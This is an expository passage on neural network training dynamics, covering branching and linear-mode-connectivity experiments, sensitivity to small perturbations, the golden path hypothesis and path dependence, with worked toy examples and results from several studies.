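Kumar and colleagues explain when a network generalizes in terms of how slowly its features change and how poorly its initial kernel suits the task. Cullen and colleagues instead explain which solution is statistically preferred, and state that they don't derive when gradient descent moves between basins. The latter account is closer to selection, because it ranks solutions that exist in weight space whether or not training reaches them.

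The accounts also differ on what could move the weights to the generalizing solution. The Bayesian argument applies to training only if noise makes the weights wander, so that they spend more time in larger regions. Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked under plain gradient descent on the full training set, which has no such noise. The slope of the loss alone moved their weights to the generalizing solution, so the volume around that solution can't explain how they got there.

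## How far training runs diverge from a shared start

A single training run shows only one of the places the weights could have ended up, so researchers train a network for a while, copy it and continue training the copies separately with different random choices. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) used this method to find the point in training after which random choices no longer affect which loss basin a network ends in.

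### The branching experiment

The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network from random initial weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, giving each the examples in a different random order and with different random alterations to the images.
4. Measure the error of the networks that lie on the straight line between the two sets of final weights.

Each network on the line has the weights αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the final weights of the copies and α runs from 0 to 1. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 values of α. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two copies. If each copy misclassifies 8% of the images and the worst network between them misclassifies 50%, the barrier is 42 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues treated two copies as connected, and therefore in the same basin, if the barrier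 was below 2 percentage points.

A straight line is a strict test, because the loss can rise along it even when a curved path between the same two networks has zero loss throughout. In the one-neuron network with a target of 2, every point on the curve aw = 2 has zero loss, including (4, 0.5) and (0.5, 4). The straight line between those two points passes through (2.25, 2.25), where the output is 5.06 and the loss is 9.4. Both endpoints compute the same function, so a barrier alone doesn't show that two networks behave differently. Copies of a partly trained network share an ordering of neurons, which removes one common reason for barriers between equivalent networks.

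Branching gives more direct evidence about selection and steering than distance does. *Selection vs Control* argues that judging a missile's guidance system requires knowing where the missile would otherwise have gone. Branching shows some of the places a training run could otherwise have gone. If early steps limit what later steps can reach, copies made early in training should end in different basins, and copies made late should end in the same one. The distance a single run travels is compatible with either outcome.

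The experiment can't fully settle the dispute, because it doesn't count the networks that training evaluates. Simulated annealing, the standard example of selection, would also produce copies that end up closer together when they branch later, because it accepts fewer changes that make the solution worse as a run goes on.

### When copies stop separating

When Frankle and colleagues copied a network at the very start of training and trained the copies separately, error along the straight line between the copies' final weights rose to the level of random guessing. This happened in every network they tested except a small one trained on handwritten digits. When they made the copies somewhat later in training, error along that line rose little, if at all.

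| Network and data | Copies stay connected from | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | the start | about 90% | 1.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.5% of training) | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3%) | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | about 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | about 55% | 24% |

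These figures are for error on test images. For error on the training images, the ResNet-50 copies became connected later, and the Inception-v3 copies weren't connected at any branching point tried.

Copies made later in training have less time to separate, and that alone could have produced this pattern. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments but restarted the learning rate schedule and trained every copy for the full number of steps. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the state of the network at the branching point explains the pattern.

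When the basin they would end up in was settled, the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were still closer to their initial weights than to their final ones. Copies branched at that point ended up separated by more than half the distance the network travels in a whole run, even though every network on the line between them worked well. As the branching point moved later, the distance between the copies shrank smoothly, with no visible change where the barrier vanished.

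*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared branches from the same partly trained network with branches from networks that had different initial weights. Branches from the same network ended up connected, and the strongest directions in their weight matrices agreed. Branches from different networks had neither property, even when they split at the same epoch and were then trained on the data in the same order. The architecture and the data therefore don't determine these directions by themselves.

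Differences in the curvature of the loss may keep networks apart even within one basin. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the branching experiment with a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The loss barrier was again lower when the networks split later. But the curvature varied along the lines connecting them, and this variation became relatively more important later in training. Noisy training tends to drift away from sharply curved regions, so these regions can act as barriers even where the loss is low.

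### The kernel changes fastest before the basin is settled

Fort and colleagues combined branching with measurements of the tangent kernel, mainly in ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Copies made after two to three epochs ended in the same basin. This roughly matches the branching points Frankle and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, which correspond to about three and five epochs.

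The kernel's rapid early change happened during the same two or three epochs. Fort and colleagues measured the speed of this change as the kernel distance between networks 0.4 epochs apart in training, divided by that interval. The speed and the barrier fell together, and the speed levelled off once the barrier had disappeared.

Fort and colleagues tested whether these early changes were useful by training a network normally for some time, linearizing it at its current weights and then training only the linearized version. Linearizing at the start gives the usual lazy network, with a random kernel. Linearizing after three or four epochs gives a kernel learned from the data, and this cut the error to a third or less of the lazy network's. Linearizing after 30 to 90 epochs, or 15% to 45% of the full 200, essentially matched normal training. They stopped each linearized run when its test error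 was lowest, so the comparison somewhat favors the linearized networks.

The advantage of normal training in the first few epochs might have come from its large steps, which linearized networks cannot reproduce. To test this, Fort and colleagues also switched networks to normal training with a very low learning rate and compared them with the linearized ones. The networks trained normally, which could still change their features, had lower error when the switch came before the basin was settled. After that, the two methods gave nearly the same error.

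Wentworth's picture of training as selection within a fixed tangent space therefore fits the later part of these runs much better than the beginning, but by then training has already changed the tangent space.

Copies of a network can end up in the same basin and still compute different functions. Fort and colleagues found that copies in one basin disagreed on some test images, though less than copies in different basins did, and that copies were more alike the later they branched. Frankle and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of test images on which two unpruned copies disagreed hardly depended on when they branched. The studies used different training schedules, and only Fort and colleagues adjusted for the copies' error rates. Either difference might explain the conflict.

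### One changed weight

In both studies, the copies received different random batches throughout training. They could have separated because of this continual noise or because the network was sensitive at the moment of branching. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the noise by changing one copy slightly and then training both on the same batches in the same order.

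Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to put a large barrier between two copies of a ResNet-20 network trained on CIFAR-10. Equally small changes made just 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and halfway through, only changes about a tenth the size of the initial weights still produced a barrier. Reordering the neurons to align the copies didn't lower the barriers, and their internal representations differed. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions.

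Training was more stable in wider and shallower networks, and with larger batches or a longer warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises gradually. Combining a wide, shallow network with a longer warm-up improved stability further but didn't remove the barriers caused by changes at the start of training. Adam and weight decay, both common in training language models, made these image classifiers less stable.

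The effect differs from textbook chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially. Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew that way.

### Larger models

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) tested how much a single example matters in pretraining. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens in 9,536 steps. At step 200, about 2% of the way through, they replaced one of the 256 pieces of text in the batch and kept everything else bit-for-bit identical. They did this with three passages and eight random seeds, and compared each of the 24 resulting models with an unaltered twin.

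| | Altered model and its twin | Twins with different seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between final weights | 235 | 533 | 44% |
| Barrier (rise in loss) | 0.148 | 4.93 | 3.0% |

Replacing one training text moved the final weights almost half as far as a new random start did. The loss barrier was still small compared with the final loss of about 3.2, though it wasn't zero. It was only 3% of the barrier between models with different seeds, partly because the loss rises so high between those models. Speck and Shepard tested only one branching point, so their experiment can't show when the basin was determined. Replacing one text is also a far smaller disturbance than changing the data order.

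The distance didn't depend on what the replaced text contained. Fluent prose and random characters moved the weights equally far, to within 2%. Fifty steps after the replacement, which was the only difference in their training, the models were measurably better at predicting the fluent passages they had seen, but this effect was no longer detectable by the end of training. Over the same period, the distance grew from 1.4 to about 235, reaching 92% of its final value by the midpoint.

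Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning from pretrained weights was much more stable than training from random weights, but that longer pretraining didn't always make it more stable. They took versions of the language model BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and fine-tuned each on several language tasks. On two of the tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Fine-tuning OLMo, a larger language model, on school mathematics problems also became less stable with longer pretraining.

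In the image classifiers, copies that were farther apart tended to have higher barriers between them. In the fine-tuned language models, distance had little or no correlation with barrier height.

### When each example appears only once

The experiments on image classifiers used the same training images many times. Large language models train on most of their text only once, and the random choice of batches then seems to have less effect on what a model learns. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) propose the "golden path" hypothesis, that stochastic gradient descent takes noisy steps along the path that noiseless gradient descent would follow. They call the alternative, in which noise leads training to different functions, a "fork in the road".

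The hypothesis can be proved for a quadratic loss. Suppose the loss is ½w², the learning rate is 0.1, and each gradient has an independent random error with mean zero and variance 1. Each step changes w to 0.9w minus a tenth of the error. Because the errors average out, the average of w over many runs is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, just as w would be without noise. The noise only spreads the runs around this path. The variance of w across runs approaches 0.01/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.053, which adds about 0.026 to the average loss.

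A batch 16 times as large cuts the variance of the gradient error to a sixteenth, and the extra loss eventually falls to 0.0016. Most of the drop happens within about ten steps, because the old spread is multiplied by 0.81 at each step. So if the golden path hypothesis holds for real networks, increasing the batch size partway through training should quickly bring a noisy run back to the loss curve of a less noisy one. If the noisy run had followed a different path, its loss would stay on a different curve.

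Vyas and colleagues tested this with GPT-2-small on web text and with a residual network on CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million synthetic images. After they increased the batch size, the loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, in some cases shifted in time. When they reduced the batch size, the loss rose to follow the curve of a noisier, small-batch run.

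Two models can have the same loss and make different predictions, so the researchers also compared the models' probabilities using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, if one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.4. After the noisy run switched to large batches, its distance from a separate large-batch run at the same loss was almost the same as the distance between two large-batch runs with different initial weights. Without the switch, the noisy run was farther away.

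This is good evidence that the noise level doesn't change the kind of function that single-pass training learns. It doesn't show that all runs learn the same function, because the runs used for comparison differed from each other too. Vyas and colleagues also acknowledge that the simple form of the hypothesis fails in weight space, partly because neurons can be reordered. The result is therefore compatible with the branching experiments. Early noise can send two copies into different basins, and the functions in those basins may differ no more than those of any two ordinary runs.

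The hypothesis fails when training repeats data. Small-batch and large-batch runs start out much as they do in single-pass training, but the large-batch runs then level off at a higher loss on new data. Noise here affects the final loss as well as the speed of training.

### Path dependence

The post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training, and describes two extremes. A circuit here means a part of a network that carries out a particular computation.

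| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | end with different circuits | end with much the same circuits |
| Circuits learned early | survive to the end | often give way to better ones |
| A model halfway through training | predicts the final model well | may differ from it drastically |
| Predicting the outcome | requires following the order of learning | requires only comparing finished solutions, for example by simplicity |

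Hebbar and Hubinger take no position on whether training is closer to high or low path dependence, but they care about the difference because it affects how to make trained systems safe. With high path dependence, developers could inspect a model midway through training, while it is still simple, and expect what they find to last. They could also change the outcome by intervening early. But two laboratories with slightly different procedures might get very different models. With low path dependence, results would be consistent across laboratories, but a model could reorganize late in training and invalidate reassuring findings from an earlier inspection.

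The extremes combine two kinds of consistency, one over time within a run and the other between runs. Using a single scale means assuming that more of one goes with less of the other, and Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether this is true. Frankle and colleagues' larger image classifiers fit the assumption when we look at basins, since different runs end in different basins but each run stays in its own from early on. They fit it much less closely when we look at behaviour, because different runs reach about the same accuracy and a network can still change substantially within a basin. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post suggested that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours, which fits these results well.

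Fine-tuning may be more path-dependent than pretraining. In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a 2023 post, Robert Kirk argues that fine-tuning is probably path-dependent in the largest language models. He reasons that smaller models ended up with similar internal mechanisms after fine-tuning only if their pretraining had nearly converged, and the largest models stop pretraining far from convergence. The later results on BERT and OLMo weaken the idea that more pretraining reliably brings stability, though they don't show that fine-tuning is path-independent. A comment on *Speculation on path dependance in large language models*, another 2023 post, cites research in which models fine-tuned on the same data ended up in different basins that generalize differently.

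### Rare outcomes that are easy to cause

Another commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected basically no path dependence in most current architectures, because training runs replicate so well. Someone objected that even if almost every random start led to the same result, a simple intervention could lead to a different one.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and the loss is (w² − 1)², which is zero at 1 and at −1. With small steps, gradient descent ends at 1 from any positive start and at −1 from any negative one. If the initial weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, a negative start is more than eight standard deviations below the mean and has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Someone could repeat the run for years and end at 1 every time, but subtracting 1.5 from the initial weight would send almost every run to −1.

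The reply measured such an intervention in bits. Each bit halves the set of possible outcomes, so reaching an outcome with a probability of 10^−15 takes about 50 bits. An ordinary change to the training procedure can supply that many. In the reply's example, a ReLU network with layers 500 neurons wide was trained on a simple two-dimensional dataset, first for about 100 steps with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights and then without the penalty. The resulting boundary between the classes differed from the one learned without any penalty, and it lasted for at least 5,000 further steps.

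The first commenter agreed that such interventions would probably work but wouldn't call this path dependence, because the path makes no difference among the runs that training normally produces. This disagreement is about the term, but the distinction affects how to read the experiments. Reordering the data or replacing one text at random tests whether ordinary variation changes the outcome, but it can't rule out that a deliberately chosen change would. Kwok and colleagues found a hint of this in image classifiers. Later in training, changes along a gradient step were more disruptive than random changes of the same size.

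All these experiments also used fixed datasets. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect what it trains on next, so a small early difference can change the later data. One commenter expected this feedback to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety in future systems.
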